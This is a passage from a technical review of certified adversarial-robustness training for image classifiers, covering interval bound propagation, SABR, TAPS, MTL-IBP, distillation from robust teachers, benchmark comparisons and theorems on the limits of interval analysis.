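With ordinary training, intervals gave the best results in all four settings, so the paradox is not just an effect of weak verifiers. With PGPE, DeepPoly gave the best results in all four, as the explanation predicts. But this reversal was partly due to a drop of 3 to 4 percentage points in the interval results. Intervals may have been at a disadvantage because PGPE started from adversarially trained networks, on which interval bounds are extremely loose. At the two larger radii, ordinary interval training still gave the best result overall.

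PGPE is also very slow. One run on an MNIST network with about 5,000 weights took roughly 300 GPU-hours. The second approximation, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights and needs only twice the compute of ordinary training. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, RGS raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.2% to 54.9%, while interval training reached 45.4%. DeepPoly therefore beat interval training by a wide margin on this deeper network, even without smoothing.

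It is less clear why RGS helps. In the one-weight example, the gradient is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, and averaging these gradients does not capture the drop at the jump. RGS can smooth out bends and small local minima, but it cannot detect the jumps that Jovanović's group had blamed.

At a radius of 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS certified 25.3%, compared with 29.1% for intervals. It reached 29.3% only when it started from weights from interval training. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes so many ReLUs unstable that the network needs stronger regularization than DeepPoly provides. If so, interval training helps by regularizing the network more strongly, as well as by having a smooth loss.

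### How interval training shapes the weights

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured this change with a ratio they call propagation tightness:

τ = (width of the smallest box around the true outputs) / (width of the box from interval propagation)

A value of 1 means that interval bounds are exact, and a value near 0 means that they are useless. For two layers of weights with no ReLU between them, an input ball of radius ε gives

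true radius = |W₂W₁|ε, interval radius = |W₂||W₁|ε.

The true radius multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. The interval radius takes absolute values first, which prevents this. In the example network, x2 enters s and d with opposite signs, so it cancels in s + d. The true radius of s + d is therefore 2, but its interval radius is 4, so τ is 2/4 = 0.5.

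For τ to equal 1, all paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. This is a severe restriction. If the two layers map ten inputs to ten outputs, their product has 100 entries, but in general a designer can freely choose the signs of only 19, which determine the rest.

An untrained network is far from this condition. With random weights, τ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of a layer's width and exponentially with depth. Two layers joined by 500 hidden units have an expected τ of about 0.056. Mao's group proved that interval training raises τ in networks without ReLUs, under further assumptions. For ReLU networks, they computed τ for a vanishingly small ball, within which no ReLU changes state. They then compared training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The methods included IBP-R, which is adversarial training with a weak penalty based on interval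 bounds, and SABR, which applies interval bounds to a small part of the ball.

| Training | τ, 2/255 | Standard | Certified | τ, 8/255 | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
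| Intervals (IBP) | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

These numbers partly resolve the paradox. Jovanović's group had ranked the relaxations on ordinarily trained networks, where interval bounds are very loose. Interval training at 8/255 adapts the network to the relaxation. τ is then 0.977, so the bounds are almost exact, at least for very small balls.

Standard accuracy falls as τ rises in both halves of the table. At 2/255 this loss is unnecessary, since IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy with a τ of only 0.033. At 8/255 the two methods with τ above 0.9 have the highest certified accuracy. Certified accuracy also depends on architecture. When the group made interval-trained networks deeper, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. Making the networks wider kept raising it, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

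### SABR and TAPS: dropping the guarantee during training

COLT had already trained on a loss that is not a sound bound and used a separate verifier for the proof. Several later methods do the same but apply interval bounds to only part of the problem, which weakens the regularization. They certify the result with branch-and-bound verifiers such as MN-BaB, since interval bounds alone would certify too little.

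SABR, introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), propagates a small box instead of the whole ball.

1. An attack searches the ε-ball for a point where the loss is high.
2. SABR places a box of radius λε around this point, with λ between 0 and 1, and shifts it where necessary so that it stays inside the ball.
3. Interval propagation bounds the network's outputs on the small box, and training minimizes the resulting loss.

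SABR becomes IBP at λ = 1, where the box is the whole ball, and adversarial training at λ = 0, where the box is a single point.

In the example network, suppose training needs the largest value of y for inputs in [−1, 1]. The true maximum is 5, at x1 = x2 = 1, and intervals give 7. If the attack finds that corner and λ is 0.25, the small box covers [0.5, 1] in both inputs. Intervals then give a in [1, 2] and b in [0, 0.5], and the bound on y is 2.5 + 2 + 1 = 5.5. This is much closer to the true maximum, but using the small box doesn't guarantee a bound for the whole ball. If the attack had ended at the wrong corner, the estimate could have been below 5.

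Mao and colleagues found that τ depends mainly on the size of the propagated box, λε, and much less on ε. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, lowering λ from 1 to 0.4 raised both standard and certified accuracy. At 0.4, τ had fallen below 0.5, and lowering λ further no longer improved both. SABR has a second control, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as ReLU shrinking. It multiplies the interval bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, so they grow more slowly from layer to layer.

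TAPS divides the network instead of the ball of perturbed inputs. Interval propagation computes a box containing every possible output of the early layers, and an attack then searches this box for the point that gives the highest loss when passed through the later layers. This resembles COLT, but a box takes far less memory than COLT's zonotopes.

Splitting the example network after the first ReLUs gives an interval of [0, 2] for both a and b. The rest of the network computes y = 1 + max(a + b, 2a), whose maximum over this box is 5. This is also the network's true maximum, so an attack that finds it gives the correct answer. The box includes a = b = 2, which no input can produce, but that point doesn't raise the maximum. In larger networks, the intervals tend to make the estimate too high and the attack tends to make it too low, so the errors can partly cancel. On a seven-layer MNIST network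 at radius 0.1, Balauca and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 98.5% for TAPS and 98.3% for IBP. TAPS also had slightly higher standard accuracy.

### CC-IBP and MTL-IBP: one number between attack and bound

De Palma and colleagues found that a simpler combination works as well. Run an attack and an interval pass on the whole ball, then take a weighted average of the results. CC-IBP averages the margins by which the correct class wins, while MTL-IBP averages the losses:

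CC-IBP loss = L((1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP)

MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) · L(m_adv) + α · L(m_IBP)

Here m_adv contains the margins at the point the attack found, m_IBP contains the lower bounds from intervals, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The weight α ranges from 0, where both methods are adversarial training, to 1, where both are pure interval training.

In the example network with scores y and q, the true minimum of the margin y − q is 1, and an attack can find it. Bounding the two scores separately with intervals gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin.

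| α | Margin used by CC-IBP | CC-IBP loss | MTL-IBP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss because cross-entropy is convex, so the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. In MTL-IBP, the gradient is α times the gradient of the certified loss plus 1 − α times that of the adversarial loss, so α directly sets how strongly training pushes towards weights that keep intervals narrow.

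In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) calls such losses expressive. An expressive loss equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the certified loss at α = 1. As α increases, it changes continuously and never decreases. In this view, the precise formula matters less than being able to choose any point between the two losses.

The best training method depends on the perturbation radius. In a comparison by Balauca's group on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 63.2% certified and 78.8% standard accuracy, compared with 56.0% and 67.5% for IBP. At 8/255, MTL-IBP improved certified accuracy by only 0.13% over well-tuned IBP. This fits the measurements of τ, which suggest that small radii need little interval regularization and large ones need a lot. Kaulen and colleagues also found that SABR generally does better when a developer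 wants high standard accuracy, while MTL-IBP gives higher certified accuracy.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Even with a well-chosen α, these networks classify ordinary images less accurately than adversarially trained ones. Two methods from 2026 try to narrow this gap through knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher has the same architecture and was trained adversarially, so it is accurate and withstands attacks but is hard to verify.

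De Palma's method, CC-Dist, makes the student imitate the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer of weights. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to the teacher's throughout the ball. If h(x′) are the student's features at a perturbed input and t(x) are the teacher's at the original input, the worst-case distance is

max over x′ in the ε-ball around x of ‖h(x′) − t(x)‖².

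This maximum is as impractical to compute as the worst-case loss, but it can be bounded in similar ways. An attack on the student gives a lower bound. Interval propagation gives an upper bound, because the squared distance from a fixed number to a point in an interval is largest at one of the interval's ends. CC-Dist mixes the attacked features with the interval ends, using the same α as in CC-IBP, and adds the resulting distance to the CC-IBP loss. Raising α shifts the training goal from mainly matching the teacher on attacked images to keeping the whole interval near the teacher's value.

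The students kept part of the teacher's accuracy and had far higher certified accuracy. De Palma's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, showed that high standard accuracy in the teacher is not enough and that it must also be robust. They also supported using the features just before the last layer.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keep the teacher out of the interval bounds altogether. Their method, AD-CERT, minimizes

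(1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L(m_IBP),

where P contains a network's class probabilities, x_adv is the attacked image, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student thus has to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original.

The first term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. For each class, the gradient with respect to the student's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives an ambiguous picture a 70% chance of being a cat, this term stops raising the student's probability once it reaches 70%. With an ordinary label, the term would keep raising it towards 100%. The drawback is that, unlike in MTL-IBP, the loss at α = 0 is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

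Melis and colleagues compared several kinds of distillation under the same conditions. Without interval bounds, matching the teacher's probabilities on attacked images preserved its robustness better than matching them on clean images or matching features. With interval bounds, the same method raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over robust feature matching. Like MTL-IBP, AD-CERT needs an attack and an interval pass, and it adds only one run of the teacher per image.

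## How large is the gap between certified and empirical robustness?

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the highest reported certified accuracy for a ReLU network is 35.8%, while the best adversarially trained network classifies 73.7% of the images correctly under the strongest attacks tried. Most of this difference comes from larger networks and far more training data, which have so far helped adversarial training much more than certified training. Weak verifiers explain very little of it.

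### Current figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. It ranks them by their best known robust accuracy, which is the AutoAttack figure unless another attack has produced a lower one. In April 2026 the leader for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a very large residual network trained on the dataset's 50,000 training images plus 300 million synthetic ones.

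That ranking covers only one radius. For the other comparisons, the table uses the adversarially trained teachers from the distillation experiments by Melis and colleagues for MNIST and by De Palma for the rest. Each teacher and its student share the seven-layer CNN-7 architecture. The rows labelled "competition" show MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen contributed to VNN-COMP 2026, with figures from Ladner and colleagues.

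| Benchmark | Network | Standard | Certified | Empirical robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial, CNN-7 | 99.43% | about 0% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, competition | 83.54% | 66.04% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 70.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial, CNN-7 | 88.23% | 1.2% | 73.26% |
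| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, competition | 57.19% | 35.49% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% | 36.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet (no ReLUs) | 54.84% | 40.39% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial, CNN-7 | 78.16% | 0.0% | 41.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial, RobustBench leader | 93.68% | – | 73.71% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, competition | 41.89% | 28.35% | – |
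| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, Kaulen's group | 39.75% | 30.67% | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 27.88% | 32.30% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial, CNN-7 | 47.18% | 17.4% | 34.17% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.17% | 13.96% | 17.87% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | Adversarial, CNN-7 | 40.30% | 0.0% | 25.34% |

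The certified figures for the adversarially trained networks are rough because verifying such networks takes so long that few images were checked. De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 test images, and Melis and colleagues tried ten. The first 500 images are not always typical of the test set. On the reduced ImageNet images, CC-Dist has a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 and 14.0% on the whole test set.

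The distillation methods do not give the best results in every setting. At 2/255, AD-CERT is one percentage point behind the competition network in certified accuracy and four points behind in standard accuracy. At 8/255, it leads the other ReLU networks by 0.3 points. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues reached the highest certified accuracy by tuning MTL-IBP more thoroughly, without a teacher. On MNIST, the gap has closed for this architecture, since AD-CERT's certified accuracy is slightly higher than its teacher's accuracy under attack.

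### Splitting the gap

Let A be the empirical robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network. Let E and C be the empirical robust accuracy and the certified accuracy of a network with certified training. The gap between the two networks is then

A − C = (A − E) + (E − C).

A − E is the robustness that developers give up to make the network provable. E − C is the share of images on which both the attack and the verifier fail. The network is robust on some of these images, but the verifier cannot prove it. On the rest, the attack missed an adversarial example, so E overstates the network's robustness.

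The table applies this to CC-Dist and its teachers, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Whole gap (A − C) | Given up (A − E) | Unproved or overstated (E − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 3.9 |

A perfect verifier could add up to 6.1 points of certified accuracy at 2/255, but at most 1.3 at 8/255. The training method also affects how the gap splits. At 2/255, AD-CERT's students score 4.0 points below their own teacher, and only 3.3 points of their empirical robustness are unproved or overstated.

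Without certified training, almost the whole gap would be in the last column. De Palma's teacher model at 8/255 withstands attacks on 41.6% of the images, but the verifier proved robustness for none of the 500 images it tried. Training with CC-Dist makes most of that robustness provable, but lowers empirical robustness by 4.8 points and standard accuracy by 23 points.

These comparisons hold the architecture fixed, which hides most of the headline difference. From CC-Dist's certified accuracy at 8/255 to the RobustBench leader's accuracy under attack is 38.2 points:

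- 1.3 points are unproved or overstated robustness in CC-Dist.
- 4.8 points separate CC-Dist from its adversarially trained teacher.
- 32.1 points separate that teacher from the leader.

The last part is a difference between two adversarially trained networks, so it measures the effects of size, data and training recipe. It matters here because no published certified network has made comparable gains from scale.

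Some of the 4.8-point gap may come from using ReLU networks rather than from provability in general. SortNet's architecture ensures that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, no perturbation within radius ε can change the prediction, and a single run of the network is enough to prove it. SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 is only 1.2 points below the empirical robust accuracy of De Palma's teacher. But at small radii it certifies far less than the best ReLU networks, reaching 56.9% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at large radii.

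### What verifiers leave open

Timeouts give a separate estimate of how much robustness remains unproved. Before choosing instances for the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six MTL-IBP networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5.0%) timed out without a verdict, after a total of about 35 days of running time.

| Network | Standard | Certified | Timed out | Certified plus timed out |
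|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

If the verifier settled every other task, the last column is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In that case, the standard network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is between 35.5% and 36.8%. This range is as narrow as the one AutoAttack gives for CC-Dist, although it comes from a verifier instead of an attack.

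The two networks at 2/255 show why larger networks are hard to certify. The wide network has higher standard accuracy and may be more robust, since its upper limit is two points higher. But it has more than twice as many timeouts, and its certified accuracy is 5.8 points lower.

Ladner and colleagues describe verification time as an emerging bottleneck, because better training is of limited practical use if the proofs take too long to compute. More computing time may not help much, however. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds did not change which networks came out best on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. The saving is six- to sevenfold in these two examples, though they describe it as more than tenfold. They recommend training networks that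 can be verified with little computation, instead of raising time limits to prove a few more images robust. De Palma adds that branch and bound is too slow to check each input in a system that has to respond in real time.

### Attacks that overstate robustness

For adversarially trained networks, certified accuracy is too low to provide a useful lower limit, so an attack's estimate of robustness can only be checked with a stronger attack. MeanSparse, which is second on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, is an example. It modifies an adversarially trained network by removing small deviations of its internal features from their average. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place, but a later attack lowered this to 73.10%. MeanSparse's extra operation can deprive an attack of useful gradients, so the later attack computed gradients using a smooth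 approximation of the operation.

The same modification led to a similar error on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the stronger attack. Later attacks have changed the figures much less for networks without the modification. The CIFAR-100 leader's accuracy fell from 42.67% to 42.66%, and the CIFAR-10 leader's best known figure is still its AutoAttack result.

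The known overstatement in these four cases is therefore between 0 and 2.5 points. The true overstatement could be larger, because undiscovered attacks might lower the figures. But for overstatement to explain the 38-point difference at 8/255, such attacks would have to make the leading network misclassify about half of the images it now classifies correctly under attack.

### How much of the progress is tuning?

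The certified figures also depend on how much effort researchers put into tuning each method. In *CTBENCH* (2024), Mao and other SRI Lab researchers put the main methods into one library and gave them comparable training schedules, the same standard of verification and systematic tuning. Almost all methods then did better than in their original papers. The claimed advantage of newer methods shrank considerably, because earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned versions of the older ones.

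Kaulen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with a different tuning procedure. The table gives certified accuracy from both studies. The figures for interval training under "Earlier papers" come from an improved version of IBP published in 2021. The last column shows the settings that Kaulen's group chose to compare with published results, and these do not always have the highest certified accuracy the group found.

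| Benchmark | Method | Earlier papers | CTBench | Kaulen's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 35.13% | 35.34% | 34.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.44% | 35.41% | 35.27% |
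| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 17.87% | 19.82% | 21.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 20.46% | 20.96% | 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 26.09% | 27.73% | 30.67% |

At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over plain interval training (IBP) fell from 0.47 points to 0.13 in CTBench and later disappeared. At 2/255, the newer methods kept a lead of at least 7.6 points. On TinyImageNet, better tuning eventually helped the newer methods more than IBP. SABR's lead over IBP shrank from 2.6 points to 1.1 in CTBench but later grew to 7.3, so CTBench had not found SABR's best settings either.

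*CTBENCH* also reports that certified networks make many of the same mistakes. This suggests that some images are hard for certified training methods in general, and that combining several certified networks would recover only part of the missing accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues mainly object that researchers compare methods at single settings. CTBench chose settings for their certified accuracy alone. On TinyImageNet, its network had 1.6 points more certified accuracy than the original MTL-IBP result but 1.6 points less standard accuracy, so neither result is clearly better. Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing each method's Pareto front instead, which is the set of results where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other.

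To find these fronts, Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials per benchmark, using an optimizer that learns from earlier trials which settings to try next. They scored the trials with fast incomplete verifiers and ran α,β-CROWN only on a selection of the best networks. This tuning raised CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy at 2/255 from 71.5% to 76.8% and its certified accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9%, without changing the method. One reason was that they restored the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, which later work had dropped as unnecessary. At 8/255, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contributed points to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at 8/255 has stalled and that future research should concentrate on this radius.

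They also criticize the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. A test set is supposed to show how a network handles new data, which it can't do reliably if it was also used to choose the settings. Kaulen's group followed the practice in its main experiments so that others could compare the results, and De Palma did the same. The group then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. All the results were worse at 2/255, and almost all were worse at 8/255. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on. Even so, the certified accuracies reported in this field are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new images.

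### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks, but its guarantees are probabilistic. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, not to the network alone.

Suppose the winning class has probability p under noise with standard deviation σ. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r, that probability cannot fall below

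Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, so the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can compute p exactly, but sampling gives a lower bound that is very likely to hold. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses σ = 0.25 in its CIFAR-10 experiments. The procedure picks the likely top class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then estimates that class's probability from 10,000 more, with a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. If the bound is below one half, the classifier abstains. Certifying a radius of 0.25 requires a bound of at least 84.1%. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound is about 99.93%, which limits the radius to 0.80.

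These radii are not comparable with those in the tables above, which use the maximum norm. A Euclidean ball that contains every change of up to 2/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image needs a radius of 0.43. This setup can reach that radius if p is at least about 96%. For 8/255, the radius must be 1.74, more than twice the setup's maximum. Stronger noise would raise the maximum, but it also makes the images harder to classify. De Palma notes that smoothing works best for the Euclidean norm.

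Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so unstable ReLUs and loose bounds do not affect it, and it works with any architecture that can classify noisy images. But each certificate in this setup requires 10,100 runs of the network.

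## Do theorems rule out closing the gap?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy trails the best accuracy under attack by 38 points. If no ReLU network could be both accurate and provable, better training would never close this gap. Several theorems, most from the SRI Lab, address whether such networks exist. They show that a network with nearly exact interval bounds always exists, though one with exact bounds often does not.

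### Nearly exact interval bounds always exist

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how well intervals bound them. Take the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], interval analysis gives [−1, 2] for the first network and [0, 1], the true range, for the second. The second interval cannot extend beyond [0, 1] because 1 − ReLU(x) is at most 1 and the outer ReLU turns negative values into 0.

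Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs has a network that intervals bound this well, up to a small error. For every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n such that for every box B in the set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

Here l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the interval that IBP computes for n. If B is a single point, this becomes the classical universal approximation theorem, which only guarantees a network close to f.

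The proof constructs the network.

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Then f is its minimum plus the sum of what each slice contributes, which is between 0 and δ/2.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, place "bumps" on the grid boxes where f lies above the slice. A bump is a small network that outputs 1 on its box and drops to 0 before the next grid point.
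4. Add up each slice's bumps, clip the sum at 1 and multiply it by δ/2. The sum of all slices, plus the minimum of f, is the network.

Clipping keeps each slice's interval within [0, 1] before the multiplication, however many bumps overlap. For a given box B, slices well below l are exactly 1 and slices well above u are exactly 0. Slices well inside the range of f on B take both values, so [0, 1] is correct for them. Only two slices at each end can add error, and together they add at most δ.

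For a classifier, the theorem applies to each class's lead over its strongest competitor. Because a test set is finite, the correct class's lead has a positive minimum over the balls around all the images on which the classifier is robust. If δ is below that minimum, interval bounds certify all of these images. So in principle, some interval-certified network matches the true robust accuracy of RobustBench's leading network.

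### Why training does not find these networks

The constructed network would be too large to build. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a grid with only two points per value has 2³⁰⁷² points, more than 10⁹²⁴. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and other activation functions and reduced the number of ReLUs in each bump. For d inputs, a bump needs 4d + 2 ReLUs instead of 10d − 3, which is 12,290 instead of 30,717 for a CIFAR-10 image. The number of bumps still grows exponentially with d.

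Gradient descent would also struggle to find such weights. With 3,072 inputs, the edge of a bump in the original construction is 16,384 times narrower than the grid spacing. The bump is flat everywhere else, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't indicate how to change the weights. The construction also assumes that f is known everywhere, while training has only labelled examples.

Wang and colleagues also showed that, for any δ below 1/2, no efficient program can turn every network with outputs in [0, 1] into one whose interval bounds are within δ of the original's true range, unless P = NP. If such a program existed, a single interval pass on the new network would give the original's maximum to within δ. But a network can encode a logical formula so that its maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment makes the formula true, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. The program would therefore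 solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete. For δ of 1/2 or more, the task is trivial because every output is within δ of 1/2.

This is a worst-case result about networks that may encode logic puzzles. An image classifier could be easier to convert, and certification needs good bounds only on the balls around images, not on every box. The result explains why nobody has a general method for converting a robust network into one whose robustness can be proved, but it does not limit how high certified accuracy can go.

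### Three points that defeat interval analysis

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that the small error δ cannot always be removed. Their dataset has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled −1 and 0 labelled +1. A network classifies a point by the sign of its output. The balls around neighbouring points touch at radius 1, and the function 1 − |x| is robust at every smaller radius. But every ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, has some radius below 1 at which intervals cannot prove that all three points are robust.

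Suppose such a network f existed. It would be negative just left of −1 and positive just right of it, so f(−1) = 0 by continuity, and likewise f(1) = 0. By the paper's central theorem, when a network gives the same output at several inputs, some box strictly inside the box around those inputs has an interval containing that output. So there is a box [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose interval contains 0. The proof for the middle point therefore fails at some radius below 1, which contradicts the assumption.

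The proof of the central theorem goes through the network one operation at a time. In the case of addition, if two pairs of numbers have the same sum, the centre of the box around them has that sum too. Interval analysis keeps only the box, so it gives that sum at the centre even when the actual inputs that produce it lie at the edges.

A concrete network shows how much this costs. Written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the function 1 − |x| has the interval [1 − 2ε, 1] on [−ε, ε], so the proof for the middle point works only below a radius of 0.5. Steeper edges help. Let

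p = 1 − ReLU(1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9)),

let q be the same expression with −x in place of x, and let f = 1 − 2p − 2q. Then p is 0 up to x = 0.9 and 1 from x = 1, and intervals prove all three points robust at radius 0.9. Moving the edges closer to 1 and making them steeper works for any chosen radius below 1. What no single network can do is cover all these radii at once.

Mirman and colleagues seem to claim too much when they present the theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy. The limit applies only as the perturbation radius approaches half the distance between inputs with different labels. At a radius of 8/255, it would apply directly to image classifiers only if images of different classes were about 16/255 apart in the maximum norm.

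Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stricter. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between −1 and +1, and the network must output exactly these labels at the points. For any radius α up to 1, interval analysis cannot certify such a network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points at α = 0.5. Once a ReLU is active, it stays active as x moves further in the same direction, so a function that alternately rises and falls accumulates opposing slopes. These slopes cancel in the real output, but interval analysis adds their absolute values, so its bounds become too wide at one end of the dataset. One hidden layer is still enough to classify any such dataset robustly. The network with p and q avoids the problem because its second ReLU layer clips the result.

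These limits apply to ReLU networks and similar ones with monotone activations. A summary by appliedAI, *boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets*, describes a different architecture that reaches 100% robust accuracy on sufficiently separated data with one unit per example. Such a network effectively memorizes the data, so the result doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on new images.

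### What single-neuron relaxations can bound exactly

The interval result might not hold for tighter relaxations. ReLU networks compute precisely the continuous piecewise linear functions. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which of these functions can be represented by a ReLU network whose computed bounds are exact on every input box. The table gives their answers. Its DeepPoly variant uses the same lower slope, 0 or 1, for every unstable ReLU.

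| Inputs | Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Intervals | yes | no | no |
| One | DeepPoly, fixed slope | yes | yes | open |
| One | Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| One | Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |
| Several | Triangle | no | no | no |

With one input, a convex function is a straight line plus a positive multiple of one ReLU for each bend. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right if the line is adjusted to match. The triangle relaxation is exact for every choice of directions, while DeepPoly with slope 0 is exact for only one network of this form. The number of choices doubles with each bend, so there are exponentially more networks for training to find that are exact under the triangle relaxation. It is uncertain whether training could use them, because tight relaxations work badly with gradient descent.

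With two inputs, even max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) is out of reach. On [0, 1]², the ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1], so the upper side of the triangle gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

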